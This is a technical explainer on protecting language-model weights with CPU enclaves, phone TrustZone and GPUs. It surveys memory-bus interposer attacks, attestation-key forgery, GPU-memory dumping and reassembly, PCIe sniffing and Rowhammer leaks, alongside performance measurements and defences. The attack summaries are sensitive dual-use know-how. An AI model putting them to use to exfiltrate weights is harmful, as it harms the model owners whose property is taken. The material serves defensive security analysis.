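| Attack | Original SGX | AES-XTS with the mark only | AES-XTS with cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reads, alters or replays memory | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Physical attacker reads memory | Protected | Partly | Partly |
| Physical attacker alters memory | Protected | Not protected | Partly |
| Physical attacker replays memory | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

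The first column of results comes from Johnson and colleagues, and the other two come from Intel's 2026 paper, which covers both SGX and TDX. "Partly" in the second row means that the encryption protects against someone who sees the ciphertext only once, as in a cold boot attack, but not against someone who watches it change.

### Attacks with the machine on a bench

For several years this weakness was mainly theoretical, because earlier work had estimated that the equipment for monitoring a server's memory cost around $170,000. The newer attacks use a cheap interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its socket.

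| Attack | Equipment | Processors | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Custom board under €50 that redirects memory accesses | Third-generation Xeon with SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Read and write access to SGX-protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Board that only observes | Third-generation Xeon with SGX | A dictionary of ciphertexts, which can expose attestation keys |
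| TEE.fail (2025) | Board and second-hand analyser, under $1,000 | Fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon, Xeon 6, AMD Zen 5 | Intel attestation keys, signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | Small, low-cost board that discards writes | Intel TDX, server SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Use of stale data and, on TDX, forged attestation |

Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, built Battering RAM with colleagues in Birmingham, and the university gives the price of its board. Battering RAM and WireTap worked on servers with DDR4, an older generation of memory. TEE.fail and DDRop extended the attacks to DDR5, which current servers use.

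Chuang, Seto and colleagues built their attack equipment with tweezers and simple soldering irons (*TEE.fail*, 2026). The attacker also needs control of the operating system (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), which a server's owner already has. The attack takes three minutes according to Schneier on Security, and about 15 according to a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

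Chuang and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a report for any program on any computer, without using a TEE. This is worse for a model owner than a leak from one enclave because a thief could use the attestation key, like those SGAxe extracted, to get the weights' decryption key from the key server. The thief could then decrypt the entire model on an ordinary computer without reading any weights from secure memory.

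The forgery also affected NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, which depend on a CPU TEE beside them. Chuang and colleagues presented a GPU attestation from a different computer as their own, and passed NVIDIA's check while running a language model's chat interface with no TEE protection. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from inside a protected virtual machine despite Ciphertext Hiding, a new feature that stops the hypervisor, but not a board attached to the memory's wiring, from seeing encrypted memory.

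In September 2026, researchers disclosed DDRop, an attack that exploits the missing version numbers. In *DDRop* (2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues describe building a board that discards selected writes to memory, so the processor later reads the old data as if it were current. The board runs at DDR5's full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. The attacker also needs control of the server, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). On TDX, the researchers switched a protected virtual machine into debug mode, which allows it to be inspected from outside, and forged attestation reports. The original SGX would have detected a missing write, because the counter on the chip would have advanced while the list in RAM stayed the same.

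### How the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD mostly answered that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel (2025) cited the 2021 paper by Johnson and colleagues in its statement on Battering RAM and WireTap, and said it would not issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw. It recommended cryptographic integrity as additional protection against boards that redirect memory accesses, as Battering RAM's does, but this does little against a board that only observes them. After the TEE.fail attack, Intel repeated in its statement *TEE.fail* (2025) that physical attacks of this type were out of scope.

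AMD took the same position in two notices, *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and planned no mitigations for either. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, another physical attack might have let an attacker run their own code on AMD's security processor. AMD also called that attack out of scope, but released firmware updates for it in December 2025.

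An update can't change deterministic encryption, because it is built into the circuit. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption engine on current processors through microcode, the low-level software a chip maker can update. They expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

A model owner can restrict which machines get the key. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting only individual processors known to be in secure places, and Intel says that platform owners can identify their machines by certificate during attestation. A key server with a list of approved machines would reject a report signed with a key from a hobbyist's server. This works well for a company that rents machines in a guarded data centre, but badly for the hospital, because its own server has to be on the list and the attacker has physical access to that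 server.

### Attacks by software

"Protected" in the table's first row describes the design, but AMD's implementation has had serious flaws. *Mior* (2026) presents an attack on SEV-SNP that needs no hardware. A dishonest cloud host interferes with the routing of memory traffic inside the processor, so critical memory protections never start. The host can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, including any weights in it, or forge its attestation. Fabricked, an earlier attack from ETH Zurich, gave the same access through the same part of the chip (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*).

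*SKYFALL* describes how privileged software can recover a protected virtual machine's data from the processor's cache. Data in the cache is not encrypted, so encrypting RAM would not prevent this attack, with or without an integrity tree. AMD did assign this vulnerability a CVE.

Side channels remain a problem on all these processors. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) studied them on TDX, where the host shares hardware with virtual machines whose contents it should not be able to see. Intel's response, *TDXRay* (2026), attributes the leak to software whose memory accesses depend on secrets, and says programmers can prevent it by following Intel's guidance. AMD's *SNPeek* classifies similar findings on SEV-SNP as known and out of scope.

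Even the original SGX never hid which addresses the processor used. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues) showed that an attacker could extract detailed access patterns by watching the address signals. This probably matters less for weights than for keys. A model like Llama 2 7B reads the same matrices in the same order whatever the question, so the addresses reveal its architecture but not the values of its weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, they would also reveal which experts the router picked, but that gives away more about the conversation than about the weights.

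Chip makers fix many software flaws, and the key server can then refuse machines without the fix. Large secure memory is therefore a reasonable defence against a cloud company's administrators or an intruder on the network, provided that someone keeps the firmware current. It is a much weaker defence against a customer who has the server in their own building, some technical skill and $1,000. The older, smaller EPC would be a better barrier against such a customer's interposer, but it holds less than one layer of Llama 2 7B, and software attacks such as SGAxe broke it.

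## Can a whole model run inside a CPU enclave?

A whole model can run inside a CPU enclave. On a current server, Llama 2 runs about 5 to 11% slower inside SGX or TDX than on the same processor without protection, provided the model fits in the memory attached to that processor. On an early SGX chip, whose secure memory (the EPC) holds less than one layer of Llama 2 7B at 16 bits, the same model would take about a minute per token. The 50-fold slowdown often cited in papers on protecting models compares an enclave with a GPU, so it doesn't apply to either case.

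### When the model is larger than the EPC

Paging, which lets a program outgrow the EPC, moves memory in blocks of 4 KiB called pages. Suppose the EPC is full and the model needs a page of weights that is outside:

1. The processor finds the page missing, which is called a page fault. The untrusted operating system handles page faults, so the processor first saves the enclave's state and leaves the enclave.
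2. The operating system chooses a page to evict. The processor encrypts that page and writes it to ordinary RAM. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025), a survey, calls this a second encryption, separate from the one that protects the EPC itself. The processor also computes a tag for the page.
3. The processor copies the missing page into the free space, decrypts it and checks its tag. If someone has changed the page or put back an older copy, the check fails.
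4. The processor restores the enclave's state and the program continues.

The operating system decides which pages move, but it can't read them. This paging is slow. *Regaining Lost Seconds* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) puts a typical enclave page fault at 60,000 to 64,000 clock cycles, including about 10,000 for leaving the enclave, 44,000 for loading the page and 10,000 for resuming. An ordinary page fault outside an enclave takes about 2,000.

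Generating text is close to the worst use of this mechanism. A dense model (one without separate experts) reads almost every weight to produce each token. By the time it returns to the first layer for the next token, loading the later layers has pushed that layer out of the EPC. Choosing which pages to evict more cleverly would barely help, because the EPC holds less than 1% of the model at 16 bits.

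For each token, Llama 2 7B reads all 32 layers and the final matrix, but only one row of the table at the start. That makes 6.61 billion weights, or 3.23 million pages at 16 bits. On a desktop chip running at 3.6 billion cycles per second, with 62,000 cycles per fault, the paging takes

3.23 million × 62,000 ÷ 3.6 billion ≈ 56 seconds per token.

An answer of 100 tokens would take an hour and a half. At 4 bits per weight, each token would take 14 seconds. These estimates are probably a little low, because the three steps that Liu and colleagues add up don't include evicting the old page. *A Comprehensive Benchmark Suite for Intel SGX* (2022) reports that eviction takes 12,000 cycles on average, which would add 11 seconds per token at 16 bits. The KV cache also has to pass through the EPC, which would add another 9 seconds at the full 4,096 tokens.

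Processing the prompt is less of a problem because the model can handle many prompt tokens in a single pass through the weights.

A model reads its weights in a predictable order, so the operating system could load pages before the program needs them. Liu and colleagues built a system that does this, and it sped up a set of standard benchmark programs by 11.4% on average. Preloading can save the cycles spent leaving and re-entering the enclave, but the processor still loads only one page at a time, and each page takes 44,000 cycles. Even with perfect prediction, Llama 2 7B would need 39 seconds per token.

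### Loading the model in pieces

A program can also avoid page faults by managing the memory itself. It sets aside a fixed space in the enclave, copies one part of the model into it, runs that part, and overwrites it with the next.

Lee, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Occlumency*, ran whole image-recognition models inside an SGX enclave and found them 6.4 times slower than outside it on the same server. Fetching weights from ordinary RAM as needed, along with other memory savings, reduced the slowdown to 72%. But Occlumency protects the user's images and treats the model as public. It keeps the weights unencrypted in ordinary RAM, and the enclave checks a hash to detect changes. A system for secret weights also has to decrypt each piece it fetches.

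Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis's *InferONNX* keeps the weights secret by storing each piece of the model encrypted on disk and decrypting it inside the enclave. They tested it on a desktop chip with 128 MB reserved for SGX, of which about 100 MB was usable. The system's own software took up 59 MB, leaving 41 MB for the model.

InferONNX splits a model by going through its operations from last to first and adding up the memory they need. It starts a new piece when the total would exceed the EPC. Operations that run at least 12 times slower in the enclave get a piece to themselves.

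| Image model | Size on disk | Pieces |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet1.0 | 4.8 MB | 3 |
| DenseNet121 | 31.2 MB | 31 |
| Inception V3 | 90.9 MB | 23 |
| ResNet152 V2 | 230 MB | 34 |
| EfficientNet V2 | 451 MB | 77 |

DenseNet121 needs more pieces than Inception V3 although it is a third of the size, because intermediate results take up memory too.

Papafragkaki and Vasiliadis report that, for all but the smallest models, running in pieces is about 1.5 to 4 times faster than loading the whole model from disk into the enclave for every request, which is very slow. For the larger models, running in pieces takes 3.84 to 6.2 times as long as using a model that is already in the enclave's memory, even though that model is also slowed by paging. So running in pieces from disk is probably about as fast as ordinary paging, or somewhat slower. Paging made EfficientNet V2 3.65 times slower than it was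 outside the enclave.

InferONNX handles only image models, and a language model would face two limits that its designers acknowledge. The first is that it can't split a single operation. A feed-forward matrix of Llama 2 7B takes 90 MB at 16 bits, more than twice the available space. At 4 bits it takes 23 MB and fits, but the final matrix, which scores the vocabulary, still takes 66 MB and doesn't fit. A program can get around this by multiplying a vector by a few rows of a matrix at a time, but somebody would have to build it. The second limit is that data needed by later pieces of the model stays in memory, which leaves less space for weights. A language model's KV cache adds a lot of this data.

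An image model also loads its pieces once per image, whereas a language model would load them again for every token. Reading the 4-bit Llama 2 7B from a disk at 2 GB per second would alone take 1.7 seconds per token. That is much faster than 14 seconds of paging, but still too slow for a conversation.

Lee and colleagues expected loading a model piece by piece to stay useful on future chips. They thought Intel might raise the 128 MB limit on enclave memory to 256 MB but was unlikely to go much further. By 2021 Intel had server processors that supported up to 512 GB of enclave memory.

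### When the model fits

Chrapek and colleagues ran the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama 2 entirely inside SGX and TDX. Their first server had two fifth-generation Xeon processors, each with 32 cores and 256 GiB of RAM. They gave SGX the largest EPC the machine allowed, so it needed little paging.

On one processor, with 1,024 tokens of input and 128 of output, they measured these overheads:

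| Setup | Overhead compared with the same server without a virtual machine or TEE |
|---|---|
| SGX | 4.80 to 6.15% |
| Ordinary virtual machine, no protection | 1.82 to 5.38% |
| TDX | 5.51 to 10.68% |

TDX appears slower than SGX mainly because it needs a virtual machine, which adds overhead of its own. Compared with an ordinary virtual machine, TDX adds 3.02 to 7.01% overhead, close to what SGX adds to a bare server. Every setup took well under 200 milliseconds per token, roughly the time a person takes to read a word. Five other models with 6 to 8 billion parameters had overheads of 3.1 to 13.1%.

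The choice of software affected speed more than the enclave did. Outside any TEE, Hugging Face's widely used library took twice as long as Intel's extension for the PyTorch framework, and vLLM, another popular program, took 50% longer than Intel's extension. Someone who changes the software while moving a model into an enclave could easily blame the enclave for a slowdown the software caused.

Running the model across two processors raises TDX's overhead to between 12.11 and 23.81%, and SGX's to as much as 230%, which means taking 3.3 times as long. Chrapek and colleagues give two reasons. The link between the processors has its own encryption and integrity checks, which slow both TEEs. SGX is slowed more by where its data is stored. Each processor has its own RAM and can reach the other's only over the link, an arrangement called non-uniform memory access (NUMA). Software normally keeps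 data next to the cores that use it, but SGX presents all the memory as one block, so the entire model can end up beside one processor and the other then has to fetch every weight over the link.

TDX has a milder version of the same fault: its driver ignored instructions about which processor's memory to use. Even on one processor, a setting that divides the chip into smaller memory zones raised the overhead from about 5% to 42%, so the researchers turned it off. These are driver faults and could improve. For now, they matter most to owners of models that need both processors' memory. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 needed both in these tests, and it ran but took more than 200 milliseconds per token.

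### Where the 50-times figure comes from

Many researchers call running a whole model in an enclave impractical, which is odd if the overhead is about 10%. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) study partial shielding, which means running part of a model inside the TEE and the rest on the untrusted side. Citing an earlier system called Slalom, they write that shielding a whole model makes it about 50 times slower "due to TEE's limited computation speed". They use this slowdown to explain why designers leave part of the model outside.

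*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) compared an SGX enclave with an NVIDIA Titan XP, then a high-end GPU. The enclave ran on an Intel Core i7-6700, a desktop chip from SGX's first generation, and used a single thread, so it ran on only one of the chip's four cores. On MobileNet, a small image model, the enclave processed 16 images per second and the GPU processed 900, or 56 times as many.

MobileNet's 4.2 million weights take 17 MB at four bytes each and fit easily in the early EPC, so paging can't explain the speed gap. Most of the gap comes from comparing one desktop core with a large GPU. The same core without an enclave would also have been much slower than the GPU. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledged this, noting that more SGX processors would increase the enclave's speed. They preferred to compare energy use, where the GPU was at least 18 times more efficient.

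SGX did contribute by making it hard to use the other cores. Enclaves could not create their own threads, and when Tramèr and Boneh worked around this, four threads made MobileNet less than 1.5 times faster. VGG16, a larger image model, did not get faster, probably because each extra thread needed memory that the EPC didn't have. Chrapek and colleagues used dozens of cores at once without this problem.

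A more recent paper, *Distilled Large Language Model in Confidential Computing Environment for System-on-Chip Design* (Dong, Feng and Wang, 2025), compares TDX with an unprotected GPU on language models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. The TDX tests ran on the same type of Xeon that Chrapek and colleagues used. The GPU was about 9 times faster for the smaller models and 10 to 13 times faster for those with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

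Dong and colleagues' comparison with an unprotected CPU is less reliable. The smallest DeepSeek model ran at about 26 tokens per second inside TDX, more than twice its speed outside. The unprotected version may have run in a software container with different settings. Dong and colleagues suggest instead that TDX may use the processor's instructions more efficiently, but this is less likely because a TEE adds work, and Chrapek and colleagues consistently found TDX slower than the bare server.

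Put side by side, the published slowdowns are much less contradictory than they look:

| Slowdown | What ran in the enclave | Compared with | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 times | Small image model, one core, early SGX | High-end GPU | Tramèr and Boneh |
| 46 times | Program reading 1 GB in order, early SGX | Same program outside SGX | Liu and colleagues |
| 6.4 times | Image models, early SGX | Same server outside SGX | Lee and colleagues |
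| 9 to 13 times | Language models, TDX | GPU | Dong and colleagues |
| Up to 3.3 times | Llama 2, SGX on two processors | Same server without a TEE | Chrapek and colleagues |
| 1.05 to 1.11 times | Llama 2, SGX or TDX on one processor | Same server without a TEE | Chrapek and colleagues |

The program in the second row is the closest to a language model on an old chip, because it also reads through far more data than the EPC holds and does little computation on each byte. Paging slows image models less because they apply the same weights at many positions in the image, so they do more computation with each page before it is evicted.

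The 50-times figure is therefore a fair guide to the slowdown from giving up a GPU, at least in 2018, but a poor estimate of how much an enclave slows a model that would have run on a CPU anyway.

### Memory, arithmetic and bandwidth

Three separate things can slow a model down in a CPU enclave, and a paper's general statement that TEEs are slow could refer to any of them.

Inference slows sharply if the model and its KV cache don't fit in secure memory, because the program has to page or load the model in pieces. Once they fit, adding more secure memory doesn't increase speed.

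The processor's arithmetic speed matters when it uses each weight many times per read, as it does for a long prompt or a large batch (a group of requests answered together). Recent Xeons have matrix units called AMX for this work. Chrapek and colleagues found that with 16-bit weights, AMX improved speed by only 1 to 4% for small batches but by hundreds of percent for large ones. Adding cores also helped, up to about 32.

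Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the processor can read RAM, usually limits speed when the model is writing an answer for one person. For each token, the processor has to read every weight but does only one multiplication and one addition with it. Each processor in the first server had eight memory modules, which together deliver at most 307 GB per second at their rated speed. Generating a token with Llama 2 7B at 16 bits requires reading 13.2 GB, so it takes at least 43 milliseconds, with or without an enclave. Halving the size of the weights should roughly halve that time, and in the tests 8-bit weights cut the time per token almost in half.

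The same calculation partly explains why the 70-billion-parameter model is slow. At 16 bits it has 140 GB of weights, and even if both processors read their own memory at full speed, each token would take 228 milliseconds. The model would therefore have missed the 200-millisecond target on this server even without any security.

Encryption slows the movement of data between RAM and the processor, so its share of the running time shrinks as the amount of arithmetic grows. With 16-bit weights, TDX's overhead fell from 7–10% for small batches to 4–7% at a batch size of 512. The overhead is also lower because these Xeons have no integrity tree, whose counters and tags would have added to the memory traffic.

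### Phones

A phone has less of all three, and its secure world normally gets only a small part of the memory. TZ-LLM, a system by Wang and colleagues, still runs whole language models inside TrustZone. They tested it with 8-bit models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small developer board with 16 GB of RAM and a Rockchip processor that uses the Arm architecture, as phones do.

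They first measured the obvious approach of allocating memory when a question arrives, loading the model and running it on the CPU. Preparing Llama 3 8B took 11.6 seconds, including 2.3 seconds to start the software, up to 4.2 to clear 8 GB of memory and 0.9 to decrypt the weights. Reading the weights from storage took most of the rest. The CPU then took 164 seconds to process a 512-token prompt.

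TZ-LLM cuts both figures. To get the continuous memory that TrustZone needs, it uses a Linux feature that sets aside a region but lets ordinary apps use it in the meantime. When the model needs more room:

1. Linux moves the apps' data out of the next block in the region.
2. Linux reads encrypted weights from storage into that block, which is still ordinary memory.
3. The secure world checks that the block directly follows the memory it already has, and tells the hardware to lock everyone else out of it.
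4. The secure world decrypts the weights in place.

After the model answers, the secure world wipes the memory and releases it starting from the end, so the remaining memory is always contiguous. If the phone has memory to spare, the first layers stay loaded for the next question.

A model uses its layers in a fixed order, so while TZ-LLM computes one layer, it can decrypt the next, read a later one from storage and clear memory for one after that. This overlap shortened the wait for the first token by up to 40.6%.

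The arithmetic runs on the phone's neural processor, a chip for AI calculations that ordinary apps also use. Its normal driver has an estimated 60,000 lines of code, too much to trust with the weights. Wang and colleagues left that driver in the normal world, where it still schedules the chip's jobs, and wrote a driver of about 1,000 lines for the secure world. Before a secure job, the small driver blocks the normal world from controlling the chip, waits for any earlier job to finish, and only then lets the chip read secure memory. It also numbers its jobs so the normal world can't repeat or reorder them.

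With the neural processor, Llama 3 8B processes a prompt 12.5 times faster but generates the answer only 1.3 times faster, probably because memory bandwidth is again the limit. Based on the measured ratios, the wait for the first token with the 512-token prompt would fall from nearly three minutes to about 15 seconds.

Most of the remaining delay comes from running an 8-billion-parameter model on a small board. In tests on realistic tasks, TZ-LLM took 5.2 to 28.3% longer to produce the first token than an unprotected system that also loads its weights from storage. After that, it generated text 1.3 to 4.9% more slowly. An unprotected system that keeps the whole model in memory starts answering short prompts up to 8.5 times sooner, but it occupies 8 GB of the phone's RAM at all times.

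An app developer couldn't install TZ-LLM unless the phone maker accepted small changes to the Linux kernel (364 lines) and the secure world's operating system (about 100 lines). TZ-LLM suits dense models best, because with a mixture-of-experts model it loads every expert, including those that the current question doesn't need.

Wang and colleagues exclude side channels and physical attacks from their threat model. Software in the normal world can see how large each block of weights is and how long each job takes, which may reveal the model's structure but not the values of its weights. Physical attacks are a more serious gap because TrustZone doesn't require memory encryption, so decrypted weights can sit in the RAM chips as plain data while the model is running. The researchers leave protection against cold boot attacks to future Arm hardware that encrypts memory. TZ-LLM can keep the weights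 from a malicious app or an owner who has taken over Android, but not from an owner who opens the phone and manages to read the chips.

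## Where do the unprotected weights lie, and who can read them there?

On a machine with an enclave and an ordinary GPU, any weights the GPU uses pass in plaintext through a buffer in ordinary RAM and over the link to the GPU. This transfer can take as little as a few seconds. The weights then stay in plaintext in the GPU's memory for as long as the service runs. The machine's owner can read them in all three places, and researchers have shown that other people using the same GPU sometimes can too.

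### From the disk to the GPU

Suppose the hospital's server now has an ordinary GPU, and the company's secret model has the same architecture as Llama 2 7B, with 16 bits per weight. The company keeps a few layers in the enclave and runs the rest on the GPU.

The model is encrypted on the disk, so the hospital can copy the file but can't use it without the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic still count theft of the encrypted file as a risk, because a thief can keep it for years in case the key leaks or someone breaks the cipher.

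The enclave decrypts the file in its own memory. An ordinary GPU can't read that memory, so the enclave copies the GPU's share of the weights into a transfer buffer in ordinary RAM, and the GPU fetches them from there. This buffer is the first place where anyone with root access, such as the owner or a cloud administrator, can read the weights. A program can overwrite each piece as soon as the GPU has it, but the owner controls the operating system and can pause the program before the overwrite.

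Some systems let only the enclave send commands to the GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is "not airtight" because the data still travels to the GPU unencrypted.

The weights then cross PCIe, the link between a computer's processor and its plug-in cards. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports a peak of 6 GB per second while a model was loading, on a link that can carry 32 GB per second. At that peak rate, this model's 13.5 GB would cross in just over two seconds. If the weights fit in the GPU's memory, they don't cross again until the service restarts. This gives little protection against the owner, who can restart the service at any time.

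Someone with physical access can record the link without breaking into any software. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Hermes Attack*, studied a customer who licenses a private model on a machine whose processor protects it, for instance with SGX. They connected a commercial PCIe analyser between the processor and the GPU, and worked as follows:

1. They first ran models they already knew, and noted which GPU program belonged to which type of layer.
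2. They recorded the traffic while the victim model classified a single image.
3. They put the packets back in order and discarded the 98 to 99% that were of no use.
4. They used their notes to work out the architecture, and read the weights from the packets.

Copying each model took 5 to 17 minutes, and the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals on 10,000 test images. The models were image classifiers, far smaller than a language model, and ran on three NVIDIA consumer GPUs (GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti). A packet carries at most 512 bytes, so all of Llama 2 7B would take at least 26 million packets. Capturing them would require a larger recorder, but the reconstruction might not be much harder because all 32 layers have the same structure.

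### Why the GPU needs plaintext

Encrypting the disk and the link protects the weights on the way to the GPU, but the GPU can only multiply by a weight that has been decrypted. Decrypting each weight just before use wouldn't protect them on an ordinary GPU, because the owner could read the key from the GPU's memory as easily as unencrypted weights.

Homomorphic encryption is far too slow to help. Attention alone would take almost 14 minutes per token in a model with the dimensions of Llama 2 7B, using the faster of two libraries that Yang and colleagues timed.

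Encrypting only the model file can leave the decrypted weights readable in a phone's memory. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, searched 46,753 Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. In 41% of those, the model file was not encrypted. For the rest, the researchers ran apps on a phone and searched its memory for the decrypted model, reporting a 66% success rate. A few developers had encrypted their models several times, but the plaintext still ended up in memory. The researchers deliberately used simple methods to show what a phone's owner could do without unusual skill.

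### Finding the weights in GPU memory

A copy of a GPU's memory is billions of unlabeled bytes, so the attacker has to work out which bytes belong to which matrix. Jain and colleagues explain why this is easier than it sounds.

The weights change at every step of training but stay the same through millions of requests once the model is in service, so an attacker can copy them slowly and come back for anything they missed. The weights are also large, and common software such as PyTorch and vLLM puts them in long unbroken stretches of memory, in the order the model uses them. GPUs commonly divide memory into 2 MB pages. One layer of Llama 2 7B fills 193 of these pages, most of which are normally next to each other. When Jain and colleagues loaded Llama 3.1 8B, 91% of its address ranges were on neighbouring pages.

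To test how much an attacker could recover, researchers used a modified NVIDIA driver to copy a GPU's memory while a model was running. They joined neighbouring pages into segments and tried the segments in different orders until the rebuilt model answered a test question correctly. They assumed that the attacker knew the model's architecture and had one question with its correct answer. They could rebuild models of up to 11 GB within about eight hours.

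### Scattering the weights

CloakLM is their proposed defence, about 300 lines of code added to PyTorch and vLLM. It makes three changes:

| Change | Effect on the attacker | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Load the layers in random order | A recording of the PCIe link no longer shows which layer is which | Negligible |
| Scatter the pages across GPU memory | For Llama 3.1 8B, neighbouring pages fall from 91% to 2.4% | About 1.5 seconds per GPU for each shuffle |
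| Fill the PCIe link with meaningless traffic | Copying 48 GB takes over 8 minutes instead of 45 seconds | About 1.1 seconds per GB when the model loads |

Between shuffles, the models ran at normal speed, because a GPU reads from many parts of its memory at once and gains little from having the pages side by side. An operator can shuffle once at startup, or keep shuffling to counter an attacker who keeps watching. Shuffling about once every 1,000 steps had a negligible effect on speed, but shuffling much more often slowed the service.

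When the pages were scattered, the same attack failed to rebuild even a 64 MB model in eight hours. A model of that size fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10^35 ways, too many to try.

An attacker may not have to guess, however. The GPU finds its data through page tables, which record where each page is. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that NVIDIA GPUs store these tables in GPU memory, so a complete copy of the memory would include them. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can read the page tables defeats their defence. If the company fine-tuned its model from a public base model, the attacker could probably also match each scattered page to the most similar part of the public weights.

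The evidence for the PCIe defence is weaker. Jain and colleagues had no recording hardware, so they logged the transfers in software and simulated the traffic. The victim was a small two-class image classifier. Random loading order reduced the copy's accuracy from about 0.9 to about 0.5, no better than guessing. But the attack they imitated relies on layers arriving in order, and they didn't test one adapted to the defence.

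CloakLM also assumes that the operating system and the GPU driver are trustworthy. It could help a company that rents GPU servers and worries about other tenants or a tapped cable. It would do little in the hospital, where the owner controls the operating system and the driver. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make theft harder, not impossible.

### What else leaves the enclave

Under partial shielding, the enclave and the GPU also exchange data for every token. Suppose the enclave does the normalisations, the attention and the activation function, and the GPU only multiplies by the seven matrices in each layer:

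1. The enclave sends the normalised vector, and the GPU returns the query, key and value.
2. The enclave blends the values and sends the result. The GPU multiplies it by the fourth attention matrix and returns the product.
3. The enclave sends the next normalised vector, and the GPU returns two wide vectors of 11,008 numbers.
4. The enclave combines these into one wide vector and sends it, and the GPU returns the layer's last product.

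This adds up to 65,792 numbers per layer. At two bytes per number, 4.2 MB crosses the boundary for every token, in 128 round trips. The owner can read all these activations and products unless the enclave disguises them, and they carry information about the conversation. If the company puts an entire layer in the enclave instead, the owner can still see its inputs and outputs and use these pairs to train a substitute.

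Attention runs faster on the GPU, but then the KV cache must be there too. Yang and colleagues describe how a malicious phone app could steal the cache. After each attention step, the app runs a small program on the GPU that reads the keys and values left in the GPU's fast memory. The attacker loads these into a copy of the same open model and prompts it to reproduce the conversation. Yang and colleagues repeated an attack of this type on a Xiaomi 12 phone.

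### Leaks between users of one GPU

Most published failures of isolation between tenants leak conversations or general facts about the model, but two could have exposed the weights.

The simpler of the two was a software flaw. In July 2025 the cloud security company Wiz described a bug in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which lets containers (isolated packages of software) use a GPU. The bug, present in versions up to 1.17.7, let a malicious customer break out of their container, take over the server, and steal the models of every other customer on it. According to The Hacker News (2025), Wiz found the flaw in 37% of cloud environments, and NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8.

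The other failure is in the memory chips. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads the same rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in adjacent rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated the first such attack on a GPU, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 workstation card with GDDR6 memory. The attack could damage another user's model but not read it. On the same card, GPUBreach, from May 2026, flips bits in the attacker's own page tables, which gives an ordinary program access to all of the GPU's memory. The researchers used it to leak a language model's weights.

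They had turned off ECC, the error correction that NVIDIA recommends against such attacks. Two cloud providers they checked also left it off by default. ECC can slow the card by up to 10% and takes up 6.25% of its memory. In September, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUThor* that ECC is not enough to stop these attacks. They flipped bits on four workstation cards (RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000), sometimes two or three close together, which is more than ECC can correct. On the A6000, they gained elevated privileges with ECC on.

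NVIDIA's security notice is dated August 21, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*. CyberInsider reports that, according to NVIDIA, the same Rowhammer patterns flipped no bits in the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested. An earlier group found most of the 25 GDDR6 GPUs it tested vulnerable, but could not compromise cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7, according to Tom's Hardware. Data-centre GPUs for large models mostly use HBM, so for now the attack mainly threatens smaller models on workstation cards.

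The LeftoverLocals vulnerability, disclosed in January 2024, affected GPUs from Apple, AMD and Qualcomm and some from Imagination. These GPUs did not clear their local memory, a small fast store for numbers in use, before the next program ran. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, collected about 181 MB per question from a 7-billion-parameter model on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT and reconstructed its answers. The last layer's weights were too large to steal whole, so the attack worked only on a public model whose weights the attacker could download. NVIDIA and Arm said their GPUs were not affected. By February 2024, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination had fixed at least some devices, while AMD was still investigating.

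NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one GPU into partitions for different users. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026), in *PAGE404*, found that partitions of the GH200, which combines a processor and a GPU in one module, still share the mechanism that moves data between the two memories. A user in one partition could measure that mechanism's delays to identify the language model running in another with about 90% accuracy, and to estimate the prompt's length to within about five tokens on average. The attack doesn't reveal any weights, and NVIDIA told the researchers that it doesn't consider the attack a security issue.

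The table follows the model from disk to GPU. It lists confidential GPUs, which encrypt the transfer and restrict access to GPU memory, only as an option.

| Location | Content | Exposure | Available protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disk | Whole model, as ciphertext | Anyone can copy the file, but needs the key to read it | Encryption, with the key on the company's server |
| Enclave memory | Shielded weights, in plaintext for the program inside | Side channels and physical attacks | The TEE itself, with current firmware |
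| Transfer buffer in ordinary RAM | Plaintext weights at startup, activations and products for every token | Owner or cloud administrator, until the program overwrites the data | Prompt overwriting; a confidential GPU |
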